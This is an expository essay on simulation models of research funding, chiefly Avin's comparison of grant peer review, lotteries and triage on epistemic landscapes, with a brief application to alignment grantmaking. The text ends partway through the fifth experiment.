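# Epistemic landscape models of research funding: peer review, grant lotteries and what they suggest for alignment grantmaking

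## What problem are models of research funding meant to solve?

An epistemic landscape model is a computer simulation that represents a research field as terrain. Each point is a possible project, neighbouring points are similar projects, and the height of a point is the value of what researchers would find by doing that project. Philosophers of science built these models to study how a community of researchers should divide itself among possible projects. The philosopher Shahar Avin added a funding body to such a model in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* and compared a lottery with grant peer review, in which experts predict the value of proposals before anyone has done the work.

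The underlying worry is older than the simulations. A community of sensible researchers can do badly precisely because each of them is being sensible.

### When everyone backs the best bet

Stomach ulcer research is one example, which Wu and O'Connor (2021) retell in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed over whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, an influential but flawed study by Palmer convinced the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and researchers settled on acid. Work by Warren and Marshall overturned the study's conclusion in 1983.

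This could have happened without anyone being foolish. Given what Palmer had reported, acid was the more likely explanation, so anyone who wanted to be right had reason to work on it. But with nearly everyone doing so, hardly anyone was producing the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

A research community has to balance exploration (trying unfamiliar projects) with exploitation (developing projects already known to be good). Wu and O'Connor compare the problem to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, who can learn what a machine pays only by spending money on it. Exploration likewise takes resources, and in medicine, where doctors act on the theory they are testing, patients may get worse treatment as a result. More exploration is therefore not always better, and the useful question is how much to do.

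Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, stated precisely the problem of dividing cognitive labour, which means splitting a community's people among rival approaches. In his example, many chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography (method I) or guesswork with tinker-toy models (method II). Everyone agrees that method I gives any one chemist the better chance of success, so they all pick it, and in Kitcher's telling they "are still working on the problem."

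What goes wrong is diminishing returns. Suppose a method with $n$ people on it succeeds with probability $p(1-e^{-kn})$, where $p$ is its chance given unlimited labour and $k$ measures how fast it responds to extra people. Suppose too that at most one of the methods can work. With $N$ chemists in all, the community's chance of success peaks when the number on method I is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

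As an illustration, suppose there are 100 chemists, with $k = 0.1$, $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.3$. If they all work on method I, the community succeeds 60% of the time. Moving 47 of them to method II raises that to just over 89%, because those 47 were adding almost nothing to method I's chance of success.

Kitcher also showed, more surprisingly, that bad motives can produce a good split. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some will then switch from the crowded method to the neglected one, where fewer people would compete for the prize. With the same numbers as before, they split 68 to 32, and the community succeeds just under 89% of the time, close to the best any split could achieve.

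Competition for prizes doesn't always spread scientists across methods. Some methods yield little until enough people work on them, so a scientist who switches alone gains nothing. A large community of prize-seekers can therefore stay stuck on method I. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory head, who can move a whole group to the other method at once.

### Research as terrain

Kitcher's chemists are racing to a single answer. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) thought that in most science, groups instead ask slightly different questions about a broad shared topic and build on one another's results. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, they represented each topic as a landscape. Each position on the landscape is an approach, meaning a particular combination of research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The height of a position is its significance,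 the value of what a project taking that approach would contribute if completed now.

One of their sample topics is how young children engage in pretend play. Suppose that studies of pretend play can differ only in the age of the children and whom the children play with. The landscape then fits in a table, with invented numbers for significance.

| | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
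| **Alone** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **With another child** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **With an adult** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Consider a psychologist who studies two-year-olds playing alone and always moves to the most significant adjacent project. She moves to three-year-olds playing with another child (significance 4) and stops there, because every neighbouring project is less significant. The best project (significance 9) lies beyond a set of low-significance projects at age four, so she can't reach it by steady improvement. Someone has to start beyond age four, or work through those projects without knowing what comes after them.

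Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape was a grid of 101 by 101 squares with two hills. Their simulated scientists started on flat ground and moved by one of three rules. "Controls" climbed where they could and ignored the others, "followers" favoured squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided those squares. Ten controls found both summits in 95 out of 100 runs, while ten followers never found both. Mavericks far outperformed both groups, and adding them to a population of followers made the followers more productive too, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture for many fields.

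Other philosophers soon disputed these results. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the code did not match the published rules. On flat ground, a control stood still 98% of the time. Scientists who wandered at random until they met a slope found both summits in 249 steps on average, against 6,075 for the controls, partly because the wanderers could tell which way was up. Alexander and colleagues attributed most of the apparent benefit of diversity to programming errors in two of the three strategies. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that, taken at face value, the model implied that every scientist should be a maverick, and attributed this to implausible modelling choices. Thoma's alternative landscape model did show a benefit from dividing the labour, with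 one restriction. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rebuilt the original model in another programming language and reproduced its results, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could alter them substantially.

### Who actually chooses the projects

By the time Avin took up the subject, the advice in this literature included sharing credit equally among contributors, giving credit only to whoever makes a breakthrough first, limiting contact between groups, and paying mavericks extra. Avin points out that all of this advice assumes scientists themselves decide what research gets done.

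Academic scientists are at best partly free to choose what they explore. There are more possible projects, and more people who would like to do them, than anyone can pay for. Researchers shape their proposals around what seems interesting and what might get money, and funders turn most of them down. Those projects never happen, so what the researchers would have explored makes no difference. Avin accepts that scientists recover much of their freedom while a grant lasts, but by then the funder has already picked who is on the landscape and roughly where they stand.

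Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research and judges the merits of theories without error. A funding body is the nearest thing science has to that monarch, but it can misjudge those merits.

Avin defines a project's *merit* as the impact people predict it will have before the work begins, and a project has high *impact* if it does in fact produce significant truths. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, ties impact to the eventual contribution of research to social well-being, and distinguishes this from effects that stay inside academia, which are mostly what citation counts measure. Funders choose projects on merit because they hope for impact, but it is hard to check how well merit predicts impact. This is partly because evaluations include information only about funded projects, so a funder who regularly rejected the best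 proposals could still have respectable results.

### Polanyi against Gillies

Funders have to choose what to support knowing that some of their predictions will be wrong, and the dispute behind the models is about which mistakes they should tolerate.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientific opinion as the judge of scientific merit. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) divides merit into plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject) and originality. Plausibility and scientific value push researchers to conform, while originality rewards dissent. Avin adds that this conflict matters for grants because the more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible.

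Polanyi accepted that expert opinion would sometimes discourage or suppress excellent unorthodox work, but held that "these risks have to be taken". Otherwise, he argued, cranks and dabblers would get in, journals would fill with trash, and science would lose the public respect that protects its independence. He gave the example of Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist who in 1947 published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing enormous energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them, and by Polanyi's account they lost nothing by doing so.

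Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science in London, draws the opposite lesson from history. In *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing*, Gillies (2006) attacked Britain's system of grading research by peer review and directing money towards the high scorers. In his terms, a funder makes a Type I error by withdrawing money from a programme that would have produced excellent results, and a Type II error by continuing to fund one that never produces any. Assessment exercises concentrate on avoiding Type II errors, but Gillies thinks Type I errors are much worse.

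One example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the 1840s at a Vienna maternity hospital where 9.92% of patients died in one clinic and 3.88% in the other. He suspected that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to the women they examined, and made everyone wash in disinfectant. In 1848 the death rate in the worse clinic fell to 1.27%. Most of the medical profession still rejected his theory, and for about twenty years patients kept dying of infections that handwashing could have prevented. According to Times Higher Education's review, Gillies's 2008 book *How Should Research be Organised?* illustrates the problem with a quality-control system for diamonds that removes blemished stones but also removes pink diamonds.

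Gillies came to the idea of random choice later, in 2012, and argues for it in *Selecting applications for funding* (2014). Researchers tend to believe in their own approach, a tendency Gillies calls "researcher narcissism". If a funder draws reviewers more or less at random from a field, most of them will belong to the majority school, so minority approaches get poor marks even when no reviewer is unusually prejudiced. Applicants notice this and propose mainstream work. Gillies proposes that the funder check only that an application fits the field and that the applicant has the training to do research, then number the applications that pass and roll a die to choose among them.

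The main example is Harald zur Hausen, who thought a papilloma virus caused a form of cervical cancer when nearly everyone else was looking for a herpes virus. When he presented his work at a 1972 conference, the audience reportedly listened in stony silence. He won the Nobel prize in 2008. His university had paid for the research, and Gillies infers that peer reviewers would have refused to fund it.

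That inference is plausible but untested. Semmelweis is also an imperfect example, because doctors rejected his finished result, not a request for money (though if experts misjudge finished work, they should find proposals even harder to judge). Each side picks cases that support it. Rayleigh's anomaly led nowhere and zur Hausen's virus proved important, but a funder can't learn from these cases how often to expect each outcome.

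The two men actually disagree less about frequency than one might think. Gillies concedes that dissidents from the ruling view usually *are* cranks. The crux is what the exceptions are worth. Let $q$ be the share of odd-looking proposals that would lead to a breakthrough, $B$ the value of a breakthrough, and $V$ the expected value of the conventional project that the same grant would otherwise buy. If the other odd-looking proposals yield nothing, backing one of them pays when

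$$qB > V.$$

If a breakthrough is worth a hundred ordinary projects, one success in a hundred is enough to break even. Gillies assumes that $B$ is huge. The 2006 paper also treats a failed programme as a modest extra expense, which underrates $V$ because, on a fixed budget, money for a long shot is taken from other projects. Polanyi considers a harm that the inequality leaves out, the damage that funded nonsense does to scientific standards.

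Neither anecdotes nor simulations can measure these quantities in the real world, but a simulation can put lost breakthroughs and wasted grants on one scale and show which assumptions favour which policy. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski defend roughly this view in *Argumentative Landscapes*, where they treat landscape models as parts of an argument and say a model's value depends on the argument it serves. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

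### The same choice in alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own account of how to achieve that. An independent researcher works on personal grants, without a post at a university, company or institute.

Alignment funders have to choose among research agendas before anyone knows which will succeed, if any. They can give most of the money to the agendas that look best today, or reserve some for unfamiliar ones that are harder to judge and, most of the time, probably worse. The people best qualified to advise them are often pursuing an agenda of their own, which is the situation Gillies worries about. A rejection may also do more harm here than in a university department, because an independent researcher who fails to get a grant may have to drop the project, whereas zur Hausen had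 an employer willing to pay for an unpopular idea.

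## How does Avin's model work, step by step?

Avin's simulation, published in 2017, follows a single research topic for 50 years. Each year, one funder decides who may work on it. At the start of a run, the program builds a random landscape and scatters researchers over it. Whenever a researcher finishes a project, the program adds the project's significance to a running total, which becomes the funder's score after 50 years. Because the random landscape affects the score of any single run, Avin compared funding rules by averaging the scores from five runs of each.

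### Building the landscape

The program begins with a flat grid. It picks a random square, a random height and a random width in each of the two directions, and adds a hill with those measurements. The hills are Gaussian, which means that a slice through one looks like the bell curve from statistics. The program adds hills until it reaches the number Avin has specified. Where hills overlap, their heights add up, so the significance of the project at $(x, y)$ is

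$$S(x,y)=\sum_{i} h_i \exp\left(-\frac{(x-a_i)^2}{2u_i^2}-\frac{(y-b_i)^2}{2v_i^2}\right),$$

where hill $i$ has its top at $(a_i, b_i)$, height $h_i$, and widths $u_i$ and $v_i$. Finally, the program multiplies everything by a constant so that the highest square on the grid has a chosen maximum height.

On a landscape with a single hill of height 100 and a width of three squares in both directions, a project two squares from the top is worth 80, and one six squares away is worth 14. Someone who starts six squares out can therefore tell which way is uphill but is still far from the best work.

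Each square is a proposal that somebody could write, so a 100 by 100 grid contains 10,000 possible proposals. Avin means the grid to represent a broad field, such as all the applications that reach one "study section", a review panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A narrow specialism would have far fewer possible proposals. For a topic as wide as the search for new cancer therapies, Avin thinks 10,000 is, if anything, too low.

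The terrain is much more rugged than in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, which had two hills on a grid of about this size. Avin's has one hill for every 100 squares, or 100 in total. In this he follows the philosopher Samuli Pöyhönen, whose landscape model was also rugged.

Real projects differ in many more than two ways, and a two-dimensional grid makes it too easy for researchers to get stuck. With more dimensions, a researcher at the top of a small hill would have more routes to a bigger one. Avin kept two dimensions because more would have made the model much harder to handle. He argues that the distortion is smaller in his model than in other landscape models, since new researchers keep arriving in new places.

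### Researchers and their grants

The model has one researcher for every 200 squares, and each researcher represents a person or a small group. The program records only which square a researcher is on and how many years are left on their grant. At the start, it places the researchers at random and gives each a grant of two to seven years.

Every year then goes as follows.

1. Each researcher's remaining time falls by one year. Anyone with time left stays put and carries on.
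2. A researcher with no time left completes the project. The program adds the square's current significance to the total.
3. That researcher looks at the 3 by 3 block of squares centred on the finished project and proposes the highest one as the next project.
4. The program creates newcomers on random squares. They and the researchers whose grants have just ended form the pool of candidates.
5. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended, using one of the five rules described below.
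6. The winners start work on the squares they proposed. The losers leave the simulation for good.

Suppose the highest square on the landscape is worth 100 and a researcher completes a project worth 64, which adds 64 to the total. The best neighbouring square is worth 72, so the researcher applies to work on it. If the funder agrees and the new grant lasts four years, the researcher will add the square's value at the end of those four years, which may no longer be 72.

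The length of a grant doesn't affect what it produces. A seven-year project on a given square contributes as much as a two-year project would have, provided the square's significance hasn't changed in the meantime.

Researchers in this model search in a simpler way than the mavericks and followers of earlier models. They only climb, and they move at most one square per grant. Avin defends this by arguing that a grant lasts for years, whereas one turn in the earlier models represented a few months, and that moving even one square means substantially changing a project's content. Going further would mean replacing equipment and learning new methods. Many researchers also lose their funding before they have gone far, so their search strategy matters less than it would if they stayed for the whole run.

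### What the funder can see

At the start, nobody knows the significance of any project. Each researcher who starts work makes the surrounding squares visible, and they stay visible after the researcher leaves. The funder knows the exact significance of every visible square and nothing about the others.

The vision range, $r$, is the maximum distance from past projects at which reviewers can judge a proposal, and it determines how much each new project reveals. The program reveals every square whose centre lies within $r + \tfrac12$ of the new project. A range of 2 reveals 21 squares, a 5 by 5 block without its four corners. A range of 1 reveals 9 squares, and a range of 3 reveals 37.

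Avin's standard setting for the vision range is 2, so reviewers can see twice as far as a researcher can move. The choice draws on work by Boudreau and colleagues on how grant reviewers score unfamiliar proposals. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, a project revealed only the 3 by 3 block around it. A referee then pointed out that the vision range might largely determine which funding rule did best, and Avin made it adjustable.

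The earlier version also used a different formula for the number of researchers, one that made larger landscapes more thinly populated. Comparing a small landscape with a large one therefore changed the density of researchers as well as the size of the landscape. In the published model, Avin keeps the density of researchers and hills the same at every size, which makes the comparison much easier to interpret.

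Reviewers in the model go from complete knowledge to complete ignorance when a proposal crosses a line, whereas real reviewers probably become gradually less accurate, and perhaps more hostile, as proposals become less familiar. Avin acknowledges this, but modelling it would have taken much more computing, because the program would have had to keep one version of the landscape with the true values and others with people's estimates.

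### The five funding rules

The funder can't commission a project. It can only choose among the candidates who apply, and it does so under one of these rules (Avin's own names are in brackets):

- Under the perfect-information rule (*best*), the funder picks the candidates whose proposed squares are highest, visible or not.
- Under the best-visible rule (*best_visible*), the funder rejects everyone whose proposed square is not visible, then picks the highest of those that remain.
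- Under the lottery rule (*lotto*), the funder draws names at random from the whole pool and ignores both height and visibility.
- Under the triage rule (*triage*), the funder awards half the grants by the best-visible rule and draws the other half at random from the candidates whose squares are not visible.
- Under the incumbents-only rule (*oldboys*), the funder renews every grant that ends, and the program creates no newcomers.

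Avin includes the perfect-information rule as a benchmark, although no real funder could follow it. The funder knows what every project would be worth if someone completed it today, but can't foresee how a project's significance might change during the years it takes to complete.

In Avin's model, the best-visible rule represents an idealised form of grant peer review. The panel knows everything that past and present researchers have learned, never misjudges a visible proposal, and has no favourites. Its only weakness is that it won't fund what it can't assess. So if the rule does badly in the simulation, the cause can't be reviewers' carelessness or prejudice about familiar work.

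Avin added the triage rule after seeing how the first four performed. A lottery gets people into unfamiliar territory but discards good information about familiar territory, which the triage rule is meant to use. Some funding agencies already take a similar approach, awarding most of their money through ordinary peer review and setting some aside for high-risk research, although panels often choose the high-risk projects too. The triage rule's even split is just the version that Avin simulated.

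The incumbents-only rule is the most conservative policy possible, and it recreates earlier landscape models, where the same scientists stayed from beginning to end. It isn't meant to represent funding the best people, because everyone in the model is equally good.

None of the rules depends on where other researchers are currently working, except through what their work has made visible. So the funder can pay two people to work on the same square.

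### How finished projects change the landscape

Under the rules so far, if everyone kept their funding, each researcher would climb the nearest hill and then keep repeating the project at the top, adding its full significance to the total each time. Avin notes that Weisberg and Muldoon's hill-climbers also ended up staying on their peaks. Repeating a real discovery doesn't add its full significance again, so Avin added three merit dynamics, rules by which completed projects change the significance of other projects or of the same project done again.

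The first, *winner takes it all*, applies to every completed project. Once the program has added a square's significance to the total, it sets that square to zero. If two researchers are working on the same square, the one who finishes second contributes nothing. In Pöyhönen's model, a visit removes only part of a square's significance. Avin removes all of it because a grant lasts for years, and someone who has spent years on a project has probably found most of what was there.

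*Reduced novelty* applies only after a major discovery, which Avin defines as a completed project worth more than 70% of the highest value on the landscape. (The project worth 72 in the earlier example would qualify if it was still worth 72 on completion.) The program then lowers the significance of the squares around the discovery. Avin justifies this with Polanyi's criterion of originality, because similar projects are less original after a breakthrough.

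The same kind of discovery also triggers *new avenues*. The program adds a hill with a random shape at a random place on the grid to represent research that the discovery has made possible or worthwhile.

Avin ran one set of simulations with only the "winner takes it all" dynamic and others with all three dynamics. The article doesn't give the size of the area that loses novelty, how much it loses, or the range of sizes for new hills. A programmer could choose reasonable values, but would need Avin's source code, which is public, to reproduce the results exactly.

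### The example of DNA

Avin illustrates new avenues with the research that led to the structure of DNA. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA was the substance that could pass a trait from one strain of pneumococcus bacteria to another. Many biologists still thought that genes were made of protein. According to *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*, they mainly suspected that some protein had remained in Avery's samples. They also doubted the result because of the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that DNA consisted of identical units of four bases. Such a repetitive molecule seemed incapable of carrying genetic information.

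In 1950 Erwin Chargaff reported that the proportions of the four bases varied between species. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* treats this as the result that finally overturned the tetranucleotide hypothesis. DNA now looked like a plausible genetic material, so experiments on its role in heredity became more interesting. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, mainly the virus's DNA enters the cell. Avin claims that Chargaff's work raised the perceived value of the Hershey–Chase experiment, which in turn raised the significance of finding DNA's structure. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, building on Chargaff's base ratios and on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, as *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts.

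A funder ranking projects by their apparent value in 1943 would have had good reason to put the structure of DNA well below the structure of an important protein. Ten years later that ranking would have looked badly wrong, although the molecule hadn't changed. The same history can illustrate the other two dynamics. After 1953 there was little to gain from discovering the double helix again (winner takes it all), and proposals for other basic structures of DNA became much less appealing (reduced novelty).

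The DNA example supports the idea that significance changes as research proceeds, but it fits the details of the model less well. In the simulation, a major discovery makes nearby projects less valuable and creates new value at a random location, whereas much of the new value in the DNA story appeared close by. *A Speculative History of DNA* credits Avery's finding with drawing Chargaff and others to the molecule. Chargaff's finding then made further work on it more worthwhile, so someone already studying DNA in 1950 was well placed to benefit.

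Where new hills appear affects how the funding rules compare. If they can appear anywhere, experience in the field doesn't help find them, and a funder who brings in people at random squares has an advantage. The best-visible rule should do better than it does in Avin's simulations if new hills tend to appear next to recent breakthroughs, because reviewers can see those squares. Avin acknowledges that the merit dynamics favour diversity by reducing significance locally and adding it at potentially distant places, and that researchers would need more evidence to say how often each process happens and how large its effects are.

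The model also undervalues work that is ahead of its time, whichever rule funded it. Significance in the model is how much people value a result at the time, which the program adds to the total once and never revises. Scientists' assessment of Avery's 1944 paper, for example, was mixed at first and changed over time, until people came to celebrate it as evidence that DNA is the genetic material (Stegenga 2011, *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*). A simulated Avery would get credit only for what his colleagues thought of the result in 1944.

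### One funding round

Consider an early year on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with 100 hills, 50 researchers and a vision range of 2.

The 50 researchers have revealed at most $50 \times 21 = 1{,}050$ squares, slightly over 10% of the grid. Some of these areas will overlap, so the funder can see about 10% of the grid.

Avin uses an average grant length of five years, so about 10 of the 50 grants end in a typical year. (If every length from two to seven years is equally likely, the average is 4.5 years and about 11 grants end.) The program then adds 40 newcomers, which brings the candidate pool to 50, the size of the original population. With 10 grants to award, the success rate is 20%. Avin notes that many real funders have a similar rate and some have a considerably lower one.

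All 10 returning researchers have visible proposals, because each wants to move to a square next to a finished project. The newcomers land anywhere, so only about 10% of them, or 4, land on visible squares. The funder can therefore judge 14 candidates but not the other 36.

| Rule | How the funder awards the 10 grants | Grants for projects it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-information | The 10 highest of all 50 | None (it can judge everything) |
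| Best-visible | The 10 highest of the 14 visible | 0 |
| Lottery | 10 at random from all 50 | About 7 |
| Triage | The 5 highest of the 14 visible, and 5 at random from the other 36 | 5 |
| Incumbents-only | All 10 returning researchers; no newcomers apply | 0 |

Peer review in this round is much less competitive than the 20% success rate suggests. Under the best-visible rule, the funder rejects 36 newcomers without considering how good their projects are, and then has to turn away only 4 of the remaining 14. Even if all 4 visible newcomers had better proposals than every returning researcher, 6 of the 10 returning researchers would still keep their funding. Usually more than 6 will, because each returning researcher has chosen the best square in their neighbourhood, while the newcomers have been placed at random.

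Under the lottery rule, a returning researcher has the same 20% chance of funding as everyone else. Researchers who win a first grant hold 1.25 grants on average, which keeps them in the field for a little over six years, and only one in 25 wins a third. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that such frequent turnover is unrealistic, since real researchers seldom leave their discipline the first time an application fails.

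The choice of rule also affects what the funder can see next year. About 7 of the lottery's 10 grants go to projects outside the visible area, and each reveals up to 21 squares, so the visible part of the grid grows by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year at first. Under the best-visible rule, the visible part can grow only at its edges, because every new project must be within about two squares of an old one. A promising hill ten squares from any past project stays out of reach until a chain of funded projects happens to lead towards it. The lottery shows its funder far more of the landscape, but the funder never uses that information. Under the triage rule, the random half of the grants reveals squares that the funder can then consider when awarding the other half.

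### What the model leaves out

All the researchers in the model are equally skilled, and they don't improve with experience. Avin defends this by restricting the model to funders that choose projects rather than people, such as the NIH, and accepts that the results don't extend to funders such as the Wellcome Trust, which explicitly prefers to fund people. But even a funder that cares only about projects will get more from them if able people carry them out. A real funder can infer something about ability from past success, which is impossible in the model because ability doesn't vary. Avin also leaves out other benefits of steady funding, such as tacit knowledge, reuse of existing facilities, and careers stable enough to attract good people. All of these omissions put the rules that renew more grants at a disadvantage.

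In the model, every funded project is completed, and none reports a false result or misleads others. The total can never go down, so the worst a lottery can do is spend a grant on a square worth almost nothing. The simulation therefore leaves out Polanyi's cranks and dabblers, which makes it a poor test of his main objection to relaxing peer review.

Researchers in the model don't share findings during their projects or learn directly from one another. A finished result affects others only by making squares visible to the funder and by changing the landscape. Avin deliberately left out direct interactions because earlier models had focused on them and the aim was to test whether funding alone made a difference. In reality, a group that hears of a promising result elsewhere might move towards it before its grant ends. It is hard to predict which funding rule this would help.

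In Avin's model, applying for grants and reviewing proposals take no time or money, so the results for lotteries don't include any work they might save compared with peer review.

The researchers also ignore the funder's preferences. Returning grantees propose the best neighbouring square even when the funder draws names at random, and newcomers propose unfamiliar projects even when the funder is certain to reject them. Avin acknowledges that real applicants write with the funder in mind. If the simulated newcomers did the same, many more of them would apply for visible squares under the best-visible rule. Competition for grants would increase and the average quality of the winners might rise, but fewer people would propose unfamiliar projects.

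Finally, newcomers arrive at random points on the landscape. Avin concedes that training, social networks and the history of a field all influence what people think of working on. Sakamoto argues that most new researchers come out of existing laboratories and are likely to begin near their supervisors' work, so random starting points make sense mainly for people who move in from other disciplines. This may be the most important simplification for a funder considering a lottery, because a random draw can bring in unfamiliar projects only if people propose them. In Avin's model, 36 of the 50 candidates propose such projects every time, at least in the early years. Sakamoto also points out that every researcher in the model depends entirely on winning grants, whereas many real researchers have baseline funding, a small, steady sum that they don't compete for and can spend on an idea no panel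 would support.

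## What did Avin's simulations find, and why?

On large landscapes, the lottery rule produced much more significance over 50 years than the best-visible rule, which is Avin's stand-in for peer review. The triage rule, which combines the two, also beat the best-visible rule. On small landscapes, the choice of rule mattered much less.

These findings come from six experiments. Every run lasted 50 simulated years, and in the first four experiments Avin averaged five runs for each rule. With so few runs (Sakamoto's later landscape model averages 1,000), small differences between rules could easily be due to chance. The totals are in arbitrary units, and in the text Avin reports which rules came out ahead but not by what percentage.

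### Peer review against the lottery

The first experiment used only the "winner takes it all" dynamic, in which a completed project's square drops to zero and the rest of the landscape doesn't change. Avin had noticed in preliminary runs that landscape size seemed important, so he tested the four original rules on grids of different sizes. The perfect-information rule came first, as expected, though its lead over the runner-up varied. Among the rules that a real funder could follow, the lottery did surprisingly well. The choice of rule made a significant difference on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger.

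In the second experiment, Avin repeated the simulations with the other two merit dynamics switched on. A major discovery lowered the significance of similar projects and created a new hill somewhere else. On large landscapes, the lottery again did much better than the best-visible rule, and it matched the perfect-information rule to within the random variation between runs.

Oddly, a funder who knew the exact current value of every proposal did no better than one who chose at random. Avin takes this as evidence that the way scientific merit changes over time, which people generally recognise but have hardly measured, matters for how funders should choose. The tie doesn't hold in every version of the model. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, Avin's earlier version of the paper, the perfect-information rule came first on both grids he tried.

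### Why peer review falls behind

Under the best-visible rule, the funder keeps choosing the highest squares it can see, and high squares tend to be next to each other. Several researchers therefore end up near the top of the same hill. When one of them makes a major discovery, the others are "scooped" and their projects lose value, even if they are years into their grants.

Avin suggested this explanation in the earlier version, after finding that the best-visible rule did worse on a small grid than the incumbents-only rule. The result was surprising because the incumbents-only funder uses no information about projects. But its researchers start at random places and each climbs the nearest hill, so they never crowd around a fashionable topic.

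Some invented numbers show how crowding can outweigh good judgement. Suppose the funder backs four projects at the top of one hill, one worth 100 and three worth 95. Together they look like 385. If the best one finishes first and halves the value of the others, the four actually contribute

$$100 + 3 \times 47.5 = 242.5.$$

Four researchers on separate hills, each with a project worth only 65, would contribute 260 in total. The funder chose the worse set, even though it judged every proposal correctly, because it ranked them one at a time. A funder with perfect information could make the same mistake, which may be why perfect information helped so little in the second experiment.

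The other cause is that new hills often appear where reviewers can't see them. Only about 10% of the grid is visible when a run begins, so roughly 90% of the early new hills are hidden. The best-visible funder won't fund work there, but the lottery funder will sometimes fund a newcomer who happens to land on one.

This is a slow way to find any particular hill. On the 100 by 100 grid from the previous section, 40 newcomers apply each year, and each has a 20% chance of a grant. If a new hill has a width of three squares, a newcomer lands within six squares of its top about once every two years, so the lottery funds a newcomer there about once every 11 years. But the grid has at least 100 hills, and about eight newcomers win grants each year, so some of them are usually in a good place.

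New hills can't be the whole explanation, because the lottery also did well in the first experiment, where none appeared. A likely reason, though Avin doesn't spell it out, is that the best-visible funder runs short of good projects it can see. A hill of height 100 and width three has only 21 squares worth more than 70. On a 100 by 100 grid, researchers complete about 500 projects in 50 years, enough to use up the best squares of more than 20 such hills, but at the start reviewers can see only about 10 of the 100 hilltops. The 500 projects cover just 5% of the grid, so plenty of good work remains, mostly in places the funder won't consider.

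### Does it help to use both rules?

On a 100 by 100 grid, the projects funded by lottery would reveal about 60% of the squares by year 50, but the funder would still choose projects at random.

In the third experiment, Avin tested whether the triage rule could use such knowledge, both with "winner takes it all" alone and with all three dynamics. The rule allocates half the money at random, but only among projects outside the visible area, so none of that half goes to familiar projects that are poor.

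Triage did better than peer review on large landscapes, but it is less clear whether it did better than a plain lottery. According to Sakamoto's summary of Avin's results, triage was the best of the realistic rules and matched the perfect-information rule. Avin, however, writes that triage, the lottery and the perfect-information rule all performed similarly on a large landscape with all three dynamics. So the experiment is good evidence for adding some randomness to peer review, but weaker evidence for keeping some peer review in a lottery. Perhaps reviewers' information goes out of date too quickly to help much when a discovery can change the value of everything around it.

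Sakamoto also disputes that a lottery is the best thing to combine with peer review, because steady baseline funding often does better in his model.

### How far do reviewers need to see?

The earlier experiments assumed that reviewers could judge proposals up to two squares from past work. In the fourth experiment, Avin increased this range on a 150 by 150 grid with all three dynamics. At the usual densities, a grid of this size has 225 hills and about 112 researchers.

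The vision range makes a large difference to how much the funder knows at the start. If each project reveals $m$ squares and there is one researcher for every 200 squares, the share of the grid that is visible once researchers have started work is about

$$1-e^{-m/200}.$$

The table gives this share alongside what Avin reports.

| Vision range | Squares one project reveals | Visible at the start | Result |
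|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 10% | Lottery ahead of best-visible |
| 3 | 37 | 17% | Lottery ahead of best-visible |
| 4 | 69 | 29% | Triage ahead of best-visible |
| 5 | 97 | 38% | Triage ahead of best-visible |

The best-visible rule improved relative to the lottery as reviewers saw further. Avin considers a range of two or three plausible and warns that ranges above three might undermine some of the earlier results. If reviewers do see further than that, the case for a pure lottery weakens before the case for triage does.

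It makes sense that triage holds up better. The half it chooses from visible projects benefits from improved vision just as peer review does. The half it chooses at random can still reach unseen projects, because more than 60% of the grid starts out invisible even at a range of five.

There may also be a limit to what better vision can do for peer review. If reviewers could see the whole landscape, the best-visible rule would be identical to the perfect-information rule. That rule came first in the first experiment, so reviewers with very long vision should beat a lottery when finished projects affect only their own squares. But in the second experiment, with all three dynamics on a large landscape, perfect information only tied with the lottery. So in the conditions Avin used for the vision experiment, seeing further might let peer review catch up with the lottery but not get far ahead.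 This is an inference from two separate experiments, and it depends on a tie that five runs can't establish very precisely.

### Would a funder dare to do it?

A referee pointed out that funding bodies care about more than their total after 50 years, because they have to justify themselves to governments every year, sometimes grant by grant. A lottery that produced many poor projects and a few excellent ones might be too risky for them, even if its total were better.

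Avin's fifth experiment therefore compared the spread of individual contributions under each rule, again on a 150 by 150 grid. The best-visible rule gave a stronger guarantee of minimum quality than the lottery when "winner takes it all" was the only dynamic, but most of that advantage went away with all three dynamics. (Avin says in one place that it disappears and in another that it is small.) Being scooped would produce this pattern, since a project that was excellent when it was chosen can be worth little by the time it is finished.

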